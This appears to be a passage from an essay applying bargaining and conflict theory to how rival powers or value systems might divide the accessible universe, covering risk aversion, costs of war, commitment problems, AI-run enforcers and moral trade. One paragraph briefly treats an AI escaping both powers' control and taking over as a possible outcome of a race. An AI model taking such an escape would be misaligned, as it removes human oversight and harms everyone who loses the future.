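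The theorem also assumes that an agreement's outcome is certain. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements with uncertain outcomes. If a deal could leave a party worse off than no deal, a more cautious party needs better terms before it will sign. A cautious power might therefore do well in talks about a joint AI project that could fail badly, but poorly in talks about a fixed division.

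Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, study bargainers who value money linearly but, with caution of Buchak's kind, give less weight to uncertain gains. If both are risk-averse and no deal means a certain zero, their degree of caution doesn't affect the Nash solution, because neither has to weigh an uncertain outcome and both value each extra dollar equally.

In a contest for the future, however, the alternative to a deal is a gamble, and caution makes that gamble less attractive. Suppose A is linear and risk-neutral and B is linear with the squared weighting. At even odds, A's certainty equivalent is 50 units and B's is 25, and the Nash solution splits the surplus of 25 equally. A gets 62.5 units and B gets 37.5, almost the same as when B had square-root utility. Volij and Winter's result would protect B only if B were certain of what it would get without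 a deal.

Each side therefore has a motive to sound more indifferent to risk than it is. A government that convinced its rival that it cared only about average outcomes could ask for 63% instead of 50%. If both governments tried this, each could hold out for more than the other would give.

### Selling security to a cautious rival

A risk-neutral party can also profit from uncertainty about how much there will be to share. Moorhouse imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who will each receive half of whatever resources become available. They may, for example, be unsure whether a government will auction off rights to the stars. The total is equally likely to be 200 units or 20, so each will get either 100 or 10. Annie's utility is linear, so she is risk-neutral and values this prospect at its average of 55 units. Bob's utility is logarithmic, so he would exchange the same prospect for a guaranteed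 31.6.

They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and that Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small:

| | Large total | Small total | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

Bob's average falls by 11 units, but he is still better off because he has more when resources are scarce. Annie gains the 11 units for taking on most of the risk. She could go further and give Bob all 20 units if the total is small, in return for 50 of his 100 units if it is large. Her average would then rise to 75, and Bob would be no worse off than without a deal.

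Annie ends up with a bigger gamble than she started with, and she is glad to have it. This differs from a contest over a fixed total, where a guarantee for one side is also a guarantee for the other. If Bob were also linear and risk-neutral, they would be back to a tie, because any average loss to him would be an equal gain to her.

Moorhouse suggests that people with impartial, roughly linear values could use such deals to increase their expected impact. If many did so, they would control an outsized share of the future when resources proved plentiful and very little of it when resources proved scarce.

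### Does the rest of the universe make values linear?

Indifference to risk can lead to extreme choices. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a future in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives within our solar system. If value is linear in resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this one. Choices like this lead some people to think value must have an upper limit, which would imply diminishing returns at a large enough scale.

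Forethought argues that such a limit makes little practical difference if it applies to the value of the whole universe. On leading theories, the part we can observe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Anything humanity does adds only a little to the total value, and over such a small range a smooth value curve is almost a straight line.

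This can happen quickly in the square-root example. If the universe already contains 100 units of value from other sources, the certainty equivalent of a coin flip for 100 more rises from 25 to 45.7. With 10,000 units it is 49.94, and if both sides reason this way, the surplus falls from 50 units to about 0.1. The square root has no upper limit, but any smooth curve that levels off only at the scale of the whole universe would have a similar effect.

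This argument doesn't apply to people who care only about their own lives or their own country. A government that wants prosperity for its citizens doesn't count distant civilisations as part of what it already has. The argument also doesn't affect Buchak's kind of caution. Adding 10,000 units to both outcomes of a coin flip leaves the possible improvement at 100 and its weight at a quarter, so a side with linear values and the squared weighting still values the gamble at 25 above the worse outcome.

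Someone with impartial values could instead place the limit on the difference that humanity makes, and ignore the rest of the universe. Forethought thinks such views have serious problems. One is that they can lead someone to reject an option that raises the chance of reaching some levels of total value and lowers it for none. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 10 or 20 units of value, and an action would add 11 units in the poorer case and remove 9 in the richer one. The possible totals would then be 21 and 11 instead of 10 and 20, so the action raises both the higher and the lower total by 1. But a cautious person who counts only humanity's effect faces a coin flip between gaining 11 and losing 9, and might decline.

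Even with a limit of this kind, half the universe need not be nearly as good as all of it. The version Forethought finds more natural scores good and bad things separately, with diminishing returns to each. Suppose one star system of good things takes A more than halfway to the best possible score for goods, and one star system of bad things takes A equally far towards the worst score for bads. If A regards B's projects as bad, an equal split of the reachable stars brings A close to both limits, and the two scores cancel out. A coin flip between the best future and the worst also averages zero, so sharing and gambling tie again, even though A's returns diminish extremely fast.

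### What many copies do to caution

Repetition may also make a cautious side behave as if it were risk-neutral. One coin flip is a large risk, but over thousands of independent flips the share of wins will almost certainly be close to half. Some philosophers conclude that a cautious person who expects many decisions should nearly always choose as a risk-neutral person would. Stefánsson argues similarly in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that governments should judge a risky policy together with the other risks their society will face, and that some policies that look too dangerous on their own will then be acceptable.

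A contest for control of the future would happen only once on Earth, but Treutlein notes that a very large universe probably contains agents so similar to us that our choices are evidence about theirs. If A decides to fight, its counterparts elsewhere probably will too. Suppose A cares about the total that it and its counterparts obtain, each has an even chance of winning 100 units, and the results are independent. The table gives the certainty equivalent per contest for three kinds of caution, each of which makes a single contest worth 25 units. The exponential function is explained below.

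| Number of contests | Square-root utility | Linear, r(p) = p² | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 41.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 47.2 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 25 |

Under square-root utility and under Buchak's weighting, the figure approaches the risk-neutral 50, so the surplus from sharing nearly disappears. Wilkinson proves similar results for a wide range of cautious agents, but also finds important exceptions. For example, if two options have exactly the same average, a cautious agent still prefers the safer one, no matter how often the choice is repeated. A division in proportion to the odds has the same average as the contest, so a cautious side will still prefer the division, though repetition reduces how much it would give up to get it.

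An agent facing many decisions can also approach risk neutrality slowly. Wilkinson calculates that a donor whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured would keep choosing the surgery over the lobbying unless the choice came up more than 2,540 times. And for any fixed number of other decisions, caution still matters in a single decision with high enough stakes. A decision about control of the entire future is an obvious candidate, unless the distant counterparts count too.

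Contests elsewhere reduce A's risk only if A cares about what happens in places it will never affect, and only if the contests are independent. Perfect copies in identical circumstances would all win or all lose. If the same factor, such as an advantage in making computer chips, decides the contest on Earth and elsewhere, more copies will do little to reduce the risk.

Exponential utility is unaffected even when the contests are independent. It has the form

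u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the side's total resources and α measures its caution. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the side's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on how much it already has. Adding a fixed amount to w multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Independent contests also multiply: the average of e^(−αw) over n contests is the average for one contest raised to the power n. The certainty equivalent of n contests is therefore exactly n times that of one, and the figure per contest never moves. A fixed amount of background value makes no difference either, provided that α stays the same.

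This steadiness comes with extreme caution about large prizes. A side with the exponential function in the table would prefer a guaranteed 29 units to a 50% chance of 100 units, of 10,000 or of every galaxy in reach. Few people would endorse that for their own values. *Risk-Averse AIs* nevertheless recommends that companies try to train AI systems towards this kind of utility function, partly because an AI with such a function would not become more willing to gamble as it grew richer.

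## The costs of fighting and the costs of keeping an agreement

Two linear, risk-neutral sides find a proportional division and the gamble equally good only if fighting wastes nothing. In practice, rivals destroy part of what they are fighting over, spend resources to get ahead of each other, and risk disasters that would leave nothing for anyone. Keeping an agreement can also use up resources, because each side may have to arm itself and watch the other for as long as the agreement lasts. For linear sides, the better option is whichever wastes less.

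### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon represented a dispute by a line from 0 to 1. If the two sides settle at a point x, A receives the share x and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. For two linear, risk-neutral sides, fighting is therefore worth

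p − c_A to A, and 1 − p − c_B to B.

A prefers to settle at any x above p − c_A. B prefers to settle if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently if x is below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer every division between p − c_A and p + c_B to a fight. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

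Fearon's proof also covers risk-averse sides. He gave each side a utility of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting everything, with a straight line or concave curve in between. Such a curve never drops below the straight line joining its ends, so a share x always has a utility of at least x. If x differs from p by less than either side's cost, A's utility from settling is at least x, which is more than p − c_A. B's is at least 1 − x, which is more than 1 − p − c_B, so both sides prefer settling to fighting.

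The proof fails if value grows faster than resources. In an example from the lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, one nation has a 40% chance of winning, and a war would cost each nation a fifth of the value of total victory. If value grows as the square of the share, the first nation insists on at least 45% of the prize and the second on at least 63%, so no division satisfies both.

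Another way to describe the cost is as a fraction k of the prize, which fighting destroys before the winner can collect it. If the loser gets nothing, the certainty equivalents of two linear sides competing for 100 units are 100p(1 − k) and 100(1 − p)(1 − k). These add up to 100(1 − k), so

surplus = 100k.

Settling saves the two sides exactly what fighting would have destroyed. If k is 10% and A has an 80% chance of winning, A will accept anything above 72 of the 100 units and B anything above 18, which leaves 10 to share. The surplus would also be 10 units at even odds, so if k stays the same, linear sides still have no reason to hurry, as long as they sign before the fighting starts.

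### Waste through effort

Rivals can waste much of a prize without damaging anything, simply by spending resources to win it. The standard model is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each side chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the prize is V and the two sides spend e_A and e_B, the contest is worth

V × e_A / (e_A + e_B) − e_A

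to A. One more unit of effort raises A's expected winnings by V × e_B / (e_A + e_B)², and A should keep spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. Two equal rivals will choose the same effort e, so the condition becomes V / 4e = 1, and each spends a quarter of the prize. For a prize of 100 units they waste 50 between them, and their odds are still even, as they would have been if both had spent a single unit.

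Neither side gains by cutting back alone. If A reduces its effort from 25 units to 15 while B stays at 25, A's chance of winning falls to 37.5%. After subtracting its effort, A can expect 22.5 units instead of 25.

With n equal rivals, the same calculation gives an effort of V(n − 1)/n² each, so the total waste is a fraction (n − 1)/n of the prize:

| Number of rivals | Each spends | Total waste | Each expects after its own spending |
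|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

*When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) extends the model to rivals of unequal strength. If each unit of A's effort counts for four times as much as B's, A wins 80% of the time. Both sides spend 16 units, which leaves A with an expected 64 units and B with 4. In general, a side whose chance of winning is p can expect 100p² units. This equals the certainty equivalent of a contest without waste for a side with square-root utility, so here too the surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead. Two sides with linear utility therefore do have a reason to settle such a contest before the stronger one emerges.

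A race to build AGI differs from a Tullock contest in two important ways. Some of the effort produces useful AI whoever wins, so only the duplicated or hurried part is waste. The rivals also can't spend more than they have. Under Tullock's formula, each power in the US–China model would spend 2,500 units to win the prize of 10,000. But each owns only 10, so even if both spent everything, they would waste only 20, or 0.2% of the prize's value.

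### How often people settle in experiments

Economists have tested these predictions by letting people compete for small sums of money. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) had 104 students play 30 rounds of a Tullock contest for a 60-point prize, with a new partner each time. The theory predicted that each student would spend 15 points. Without any way to settle, they spent 29.3 on average, which left the average pair with only 1.4 of the 60 points.

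In other groups, one student in each pair could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest, and anyone who accepted had to keep to the deal. With this option, 68% of pairs avoided the contest, and pairs kept 42.8 points on average. In theory, every pair would settle for a payment of 15 points, since the contest should have been worth no more than that to the recipient. But the average rejected offer was 23.3 points, and the contest turned out to be worth only about 3.5. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning for its own sake, or resented a partner who had done nothing to earn the stronger position.

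When the recipient could take the payment and fight anyway, only 14% of pairs avoided the contest, though the theory predicted that none would. Pairs in this group also spent less when they did fight, and they kept 18.7 points on average.

An agreed lottery can replace a payment when the prize is hard to divide. In their study of unequal rivals, Kimbrough and colleagues let pairs replace the contest with a binding toss of a fair coin for 100 points. A side four times as strong as its rival should refuse, because the coin is worth 50 points to it and the contest is worth 64. In this model, the stronger side accepts a fair coin only if it is less than about 2.4 times as strong as its rival, which corresponds to a 71% chance of winning the contest. A coin weighted 80–20 would solve the problem, because it is worth 80 points to the strong side and 20 to the weak one. In the experiment, the fair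 coin prevented some fights between nearly equal rivals, as predicted, but also some between very unequal ones.

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), the loser of a similar coin toss could refuse the result and fight. Purely self-interested losers would always refuse, but among the 198 participants, pairs avoided a fight 54% of the time when the toss was automatic and 41% when both had to choose it. When they also had to pay 5 points each for the toss, the figure fell to 20%, mainly because few pairs chose it. Pairs that did pay kept to the result 76% of the time.

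Participants in that experiment stayed with the same partner for 30 rounds, so a loser who conceded could hope that the partner would concede next time. The loser of a contest for the whole future could not hope for that. The more relevant result is probably the large difference between binding and non-binding payments when partners change every round.

### What counts as a large cost on a cosmic scale

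Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from each other have large costs even if a war would do only modest damage. When the stakes are the whole accessible universe, even terrible damage can be a small cost to a side with linear values. Humanity uses roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's energy output, and the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. If a war ruined today's economy but the survivors eventually rebuilt it, the direct loss would be a negligible fraction of what the winner could later control.

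The war would also delay expansion into space. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of wellbeing, should prioritise safety (the probability that colonisation happens at all) over speed. He held this even though each year of delay means losing an enormous number of good lives that the accessible universe could have supported.

A rough calculation shows how different the two costs are. Suppose the resources in reach will stay usable for a billion years and produce equal value in each year. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction is as bad as a delay of ten million years. On these assumptions, a linear side should value the consequences of fighting as follows:

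| Consequence of fighting | Fraction of the future lost (k) |
|---|---|
| Expansion starts 10 years later | 0.000001% |
| Expansion starts 1,000 years later | 0.0001% |
| 1% chance of extinction | 1% |
| Rivals burn a tenth of all reachable resources in a race | 10% |

The last row describes a danger that could arise long after any contest on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that if anyone may keep whatever they can grab, groups might use up the energy of whole stars to send more probes at slightly higher speeds. Nobody knows whether a star can be harvested that quickly, so the amount of waste is unclear, but in the worst case it could consume much of the value of the future. The rivals would be using up the prize itself, so Tullock's formula could apply without the limit that today's small economies impose.

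Extinction counts as a deadweight cost only if both sides lose by it. If a war killed everyone but left most ecosystems intact, a group that wants untouched wilderness would get much of what it wanted. If the US and China race and an AI escapes the control of both, both lose the prize, so the AI's takeover is a deadweight cost. But in a contest between humanity and that AI, the takeover is a victory for one side and adds nothing to k.

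For a government that cares mainly about its citizens over the next few decades, a ruined economy might be almost as bad as losing the contest. It probably also has steeply diminishing returns to a larger share of the future, so it has two strong reasons to settle, while a linear, risk-neutral side may have only a weak one.

Bostrom's comparison also implies that linear sides should be willing to negotiate slowly. They would lose a hundred-millionth of the future during ten years of talks, so they should accept the delay if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than that. Delay is dangerous, though, because one side might use the time to win.

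### When peace wastes more than war

Armed rivals have to keep paying to maintain an agreement, while a decisive war might have to be fought only once. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested how people respond to this difference. They paired up 72 students. Each student paid 30 points for arms, then chose whether to split a 100-point prize or fight for it. If both chose to split, each was left with 20 points after paying for arms. If either chose to fight, 30 points of the prize were destroyed and a computer randomly picked one student to receive the other 70. After paying for arms, the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 30.

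The game could then continue for more rounds. Students who had split the prize kept paying for arms and earned 20 points each per round. After a fight, the winner received the full 100 points in every later round and no longer needed arms, while the loser received nothing. Students chose once for the whole game, knowing the chance of another round.

| Chance of another round | Each expects from splitting | Each expects from fighting | Pairs in which both chose to split |
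|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 8% |

When the chance of another round is 75%, a pair can expect three more rounds. If they keep the peace, they will spend 180 points on arms over those rounds, while a fight destroys only 30. Fighting becomes the better choice once the chance of another round is above one third. Most students responded in the predicted direction, although about half the pairs fought even when the game had only one round and peace was clearly better.

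A long future together makes rivals less likely to cooperate here, because a fight removes the loser for good. This reverses the effect people often expect, in which rivals cooperate more because each can punish the other for cheating. A division of the cosmos might last billions of years, so even modest running costs matter a great deal to a side that gives the distant future full weight. McBride and Skaperdas report that states spent on average about 2.5% of their GDP on their militaries in 2007. If two linear sides kept up that level of spending forever, it would be as bad for them as a 2.5% chance of extinction.

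This comparison assumes that the winner of a war could disarm. But a winner whose colonies drift apart over millions of years might need about as much policing as two rivals would. Only the cost of guarding against the rival beyond what a winner would spend on policing anyway counts against a settlement.

Agreements can also collapse. Suppose the chance of this is q, and a collapse leaves both sides with nothing. If A's share of the 100 units is s, A prefers settling when (1 − q)s is more than 100p(1 − k), and B prefers it when (1 − q)(100 − s) is more than 100(1 − p)(1 − k). Adding the two conditions gives 100(1 − q) > 100(1 − k), so linear sides should settle only if

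q < k.

Conversely, if q is less than k, a division in proportion to the odds satisfies both conditions. If the agreement also spends a fraction m of all resources on arms and monitoring, the condition becomes (1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − k. For example, if fighting would destroy 10% of the prize and arms and monitoring take 4%, the chance of collapse must be below 6.25%.

Sides with diminishing returns can accept a much higher risk that an agreement will fail. Even if fighting had no costs, the highest acceptable risk for an equal split at even odds would be just under 30% with square-root utility, as in the earlier example of betrayal. The corresponding limit in the US–China model is 46% if a collapse leaves each power with a single unit. Forethought's essay on early deals says that parties can accept some chance of failure if an agreement is attractive enough. This is true of its two risk-averse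 powers, but two powers with linear utility could accept almost no risk of failure if war between them carried a 1% chance of extinction and no other large cost.

The rule is less strict if some value remains after an agreement collapses. Suppose a collapse only returns the two sides to the contest they had avoided, at the same odds and with the same losses. An agreement without running costs is then worth trying however likely it is to fail, because the two sides lose k only if it fails.

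If a collapse means that B seizes everything without destroying anything, A can ask for a larger share as compensation. Suppose the odds are even, k is 2% and B has a 10% chance of seizing everything. A then needs at least 54.4 units instead of 49, and B still expects more than it would get by fighting. But a smaller share for B also increases what B would gain by breaking the agreement.

### Why a side might break its word

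Each side may know that an agreement is better for both and still be unable to trust the other to keep it. Fearon called this a commitment problem and illustrated it with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't deter them, because the victim would be unable to retaliate.

Rivals are in a similar position when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two linear sides are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first has a 55% chance of winning. If fighting destroys 2% of the prize, a surprise attack is worth 0.55 × 98 = 53.9 units to either side. Both would need at least that much to remain peaceful, and 107.8 units are more than there are. In general, let f be the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if it defends. Linear sides can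 keep the peace only if

(1 − k)(1 + f) ≤ 1.

When k is 2%, an advantage of just over two percentage points rules out every stable division. Two sides with square-root utility would still have stable divisions available in this example, because a surprise attack would be worth only about 30 units to each.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had often made peace impossible. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought it very important to strike first, he found no sign that they reasoned that one side would attack regardless of how they settled their disputes. He thought such advantages usually narrow the bargaining range and make other obstacles harder to overcome. This is less reassuring for linear sides in a contest for the cosmos, whose range may already be only a percentage point or two wide.

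A shift in power can cause the same problem without any surprise. Suppose B has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only 10% next year, and k is again 2%. Fighting now is worth 49 units to B. A could promise B 50 units, but next year B would accept as little as 9.8, and A would have no reason to give more. B may therefore attack now, even though both sides agree about the odds and understand each other perfectly. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and would attack even if it were sure of never being attacked. A country that sees its rival about to build AGI could reason this way.

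Fearon noted that the rising side can sometimes prevent such an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that acquired territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. In an AI race, the equivalent might be sharing computer chips or trained models, although a power that did so would give up much of its lead.

The resources the two sides are dividing can themselves be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more. The refusal led to a war that Fearon thought both sides had clearly wanted to avoid. An agreement to divide the stars may be especially prone to this problem, since whoever receives a star system can use its energy to build weapons or launch more probes.

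### Ways to enforce a division of the future

Forethought's essay on early deals considers what could restrain a power that no longer fears sanctions or a bad reputation. One possibility is balanced growth, in which two powers expand at the same rate and each punishes the other's small violations with small penalties. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Nuclear arms treaties similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and one limited missile defences so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. The main weakness of balanced growth is that a power might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away. Both powers would also have to keep spending resources to maintain the balance.

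Staged terms, which leave most of the division for later talks, suit sides with linear utility better than risk-averse ones. But the sides would then compete to be stronger when talks resume. That would be another Tullock contest, and it could use up much of what the agreement was supposed to save.

AI might also let a power bind itself to an agreement. Each side could hand control of its retaliation to AI systems that would punish a violation even when punishment no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles after an enemy strike, was a crude version of this. A power could also build systems that would damage its own territory if it broke the agreement. In either case, the other side would have to check that the system will do what its builders promise, which could be as hard as checking for hidden weapons. A false alarm could also cause a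 collapse that leaves both sides with nothing.

Alternatively, the two powers could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial army controlled by AI systems that uphold the agreement. In the past, anyone who captured a force strong enough to police great powers could have used it to rule them. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to inspect, but no one has built one yet. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that each would find it harder to manage without the other. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but acknowledges that leaders may find them too strange and untested to rely on.

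Distance makes enforcement much harder once the two sides have spread into space. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal describes a deal in which Earl, on Earth, uses some resources for a project that Andy values, while Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, does the same for Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may find out only after keeping his side of the bargain for 2 million years. Threats of punishment are also weak, because the inhabitants of nearby galaxies would take millions of years to respond to an invasion, and each group would prefer to leave the job to another.

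Under the proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI enforcer, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony the probe founds. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies. People would have to delay expansion until they had designed the system and agreed on its rules, but by Bostrom's reasoning a linear side would lose very little even from a delay of centuries.

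The main drawbacks come from the nightwatchmen's power. A bad set of rules could become permanent, but rules that are easy to change might end up allowing the dangers they were meant to prevent. The nightwatchmen would probably have to monitor every large industrial site in every settled star system, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless designers could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

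Identical overseers could also share a fatal flaw. Forethought suggests using several designs, but notes that more designs make it more likely that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of failing and losing everything under its control. Using a single design then carries a 1% chance of losing the whole future. With ten designs, each in charge of a tenth of the settled stars, the expected loss is still 1%, so variety doesn't help a linear, risk-neutral side, though a more cautious side would prefer it. But if one rogue colony could destroy all the others, perhaps through an unknown physical process that spreads at the speed of light, ten designs would raise the chance of losing everything from 1% to almost 10%. Two linear sides would then do better to fight first and let the winner expand alone, unless the fight would destroy at least as much or the winner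 would need the same overseers.

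## Demands that can be met together

Settling preserves resources that a fight would destroy, and it can also let both sides get more value from the same resources. Sharing and gambling were equally good for linear, risk-neutral sides because each unit that served one side was lost to the other. Many value systems are less opposed than that. If two sides want different things from the universe, or can both benefit from the same use of it, both may do much better by sharing, even when fighting would destroy nothing and both are risk-neutral.

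### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a change of diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

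Suppose they had instead competed for the right to run both their lives. If Victoria won, she could stop Paul eating meat without giving the poor anything in return, and redirect his donations to animals. After a total victory the loser has nothing left to trade, so the winner has no reason to do even easy favours unless it happens to care. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could easily improve it. A minority that cares a great deal could trade a small part of its own resources for the improvement. If it had gambled those resources and lost, it would have to rely on the winner's goodwill.

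People who directly oppose each other on an issue can still trade. Ord imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and the other about to give the same amount to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still work if they are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each values the two opposing donations at a net $500 for their own side. They should still switch if a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign.

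Sometimes two sides can gain only by joining forces on one side's project. In another of Ord's cases, two people plan to spend an afternoon on separate projects, and each would rather work alone than help the other. Suppose working alone is worth 4 to each, joint work on one's own project 10, and joint work on the other's project 3. They could agree to toss a coin for the project, a lottery worth 6.5 to each. Or they could choose one project, and the person who gets help could move some charitable donations to a cause the helper prefers. In Ord's example, this compensation leaves both better off than the coin toss would, because they also value the donations differently: moving them matters more to the helper than to the donor.

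### Different places, times and kinds of resource

Many moral trades work because the same thing is worth more in one place than in another. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. A vote for Gore was far more likely to affect the result in a close state, while a vote for Nader counted equally anywhere towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. The swap therefore helped Gore without reducing Nader's national total. The Nader supporters gained too, because they preferred Gore to the Republican candidate, George W. Bush.

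The division of the galaxies between a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians works similarly. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could ever affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe. An online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies could be colonised, and other estimates reach 20 billion.

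Suppose the common-sense group would get 99% of what it could ever want from the Milky Way alone. The utilitarians are linear and risk-neutral, and each side has an even chance of winning a contest for everything. As a percentage of the most that each could achieve, the options are worth:

| | Contest at even odds | Common-sense group takes the Milky Way, utilitarians take the rest |
|---|---|---|
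| Common-sense group | 50% | 99% |
| Total utilitarians | 50% | 99.99999997% |

The utilitarians give up only one of 4 billion galaxies, so they should accept this division unless they are almost perfectly certain of winning. The common-sense group should accept it unless its own chance of winning is above 99%. The utilitarians' linear values don't prevent a deal, because the other side asks for so little. At even odds, the utilitarians need just over 2 billion galaxies to prefer a deal and the common-sense group needs less than one, so about 2 billion are left over.

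The 99% figure depends on the common-sense group not much minding what happens in other galaxies. If it finds a universe full of tiny blissful minds repugnant, it may want a say over those galaxies too. Forethought warns that a majority could also use its votes to ban whatever a minority values most. The utilitarians would then lose nearly everything, even though the majority might have lost almost nothing by allowing their projects in distant galaxies.

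A group's wants may also grow. People who value food and comfort with diminishing returns often have other aims, some of which may be linear. Forethought points out that if such people bargained today, the goods they need most might provide most of what they want. Once they were very rich, they would put additional resources toward their linear aims, which no single galaxy could satisfy. The Milky Way division is therefore easiest to agree on while the common-sense group still wants little, although its members might later regret giving up the other galaxies for so little in return.

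Two sides that both value resources linearly can still gain from dividing them if they want different ones. Suppose there are 50 systems with habitable planets and 50 bright stars without planets. A values each planetary system at 3 and each bright star at 1, and B values them the other way round. Either side would get 200 from owning everything, so a winner-take-all contest at even odds is worth 100 to each. If A takes all the planetary systems and B takes all the bright stars, each gets 150.

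The gain doesn't depend on even odds. If A has an 80% chance of winning, it will settle only for at least 160. It could take all 50 planetary systems and 10 bright stars, which are worth 160 to A. The other 40 stars would give B 120, compared with the 40 it could expect from fighting. Giving A one more star would leave both better off than fighting. Some division beats the gamble at any odds short of certainty, provided the two sides value the resources in different proportions. If both care only about energy, wherever it comes from, a division can only match the gamble.

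Location can create such differences because the expansion of space will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, in about 150 billion years by Ord's estimate. After that, anyone in the Milky Way will be able to reach only the 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, which gravity holds together. A side that wants a single civilisation in lasting contact may therefore care mostly about the Local Group's 55 galaxies, while a side that wants as many flourishing minds as possible can use isolated galaxies just as well.

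Similarly, a government that wants to help people alive today could take more of the resources available soon, while a more patient side takes a larger share later. A side indifferent to risk could also accept distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled, as Annie took on Bob's risk. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) predicts that people with diminishing returns might trade away most of their resources this way.

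Advanced technology could weaken some of these differences. If people can take planets apart and turn the material into computers, a side that once needed a rocky planet for mining may no longer prefer it to other planets. Preferences about location and time should last longer, because technology can't bring a distant galaxy closer.

The two sides also need to know what each would do without a deal. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and considers it a serious obstacle to moral trade. Victoria gains nothing from paying Paul to become a vegetarian if he was about to become one anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. In negotiations over the galaxies, a side could similarly pretend to care about places it hardly values and then demand concessions from its rival for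 giving them up, which comes close to extortion.

### One use that serves two views

Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both. Forethought gives the example of one group that values only bliss and another that mainly values wisdom. On their own, the first group would create blissful minds with little wisdom, and the second would create wise minds with little bliss. If they worked together, they might create minds that are both very blissful and very wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good.

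Suppose devoting all resources to a hybrid gives each side a fraction h of the most it could get from having everything to itself. If a side is linear and risk-neutral, and gets nothing when it loses, the contest is worth a fraction equal to its chance of winning. The hybrid therefore beats the gamble for both sides when

h > each side's chance of winning.

At even odds, both sides prefer a compromise to the gamble only if h, the fraction of a full win's value that each side gets, is above one half. Tomasik's compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists meets this condition, since it was worth 60 out of 100 to each movement, which makes h 0.6. If the ecologists had a 70% chance of winning, they would reject the compromise because the gamble would be worth 70 to them.

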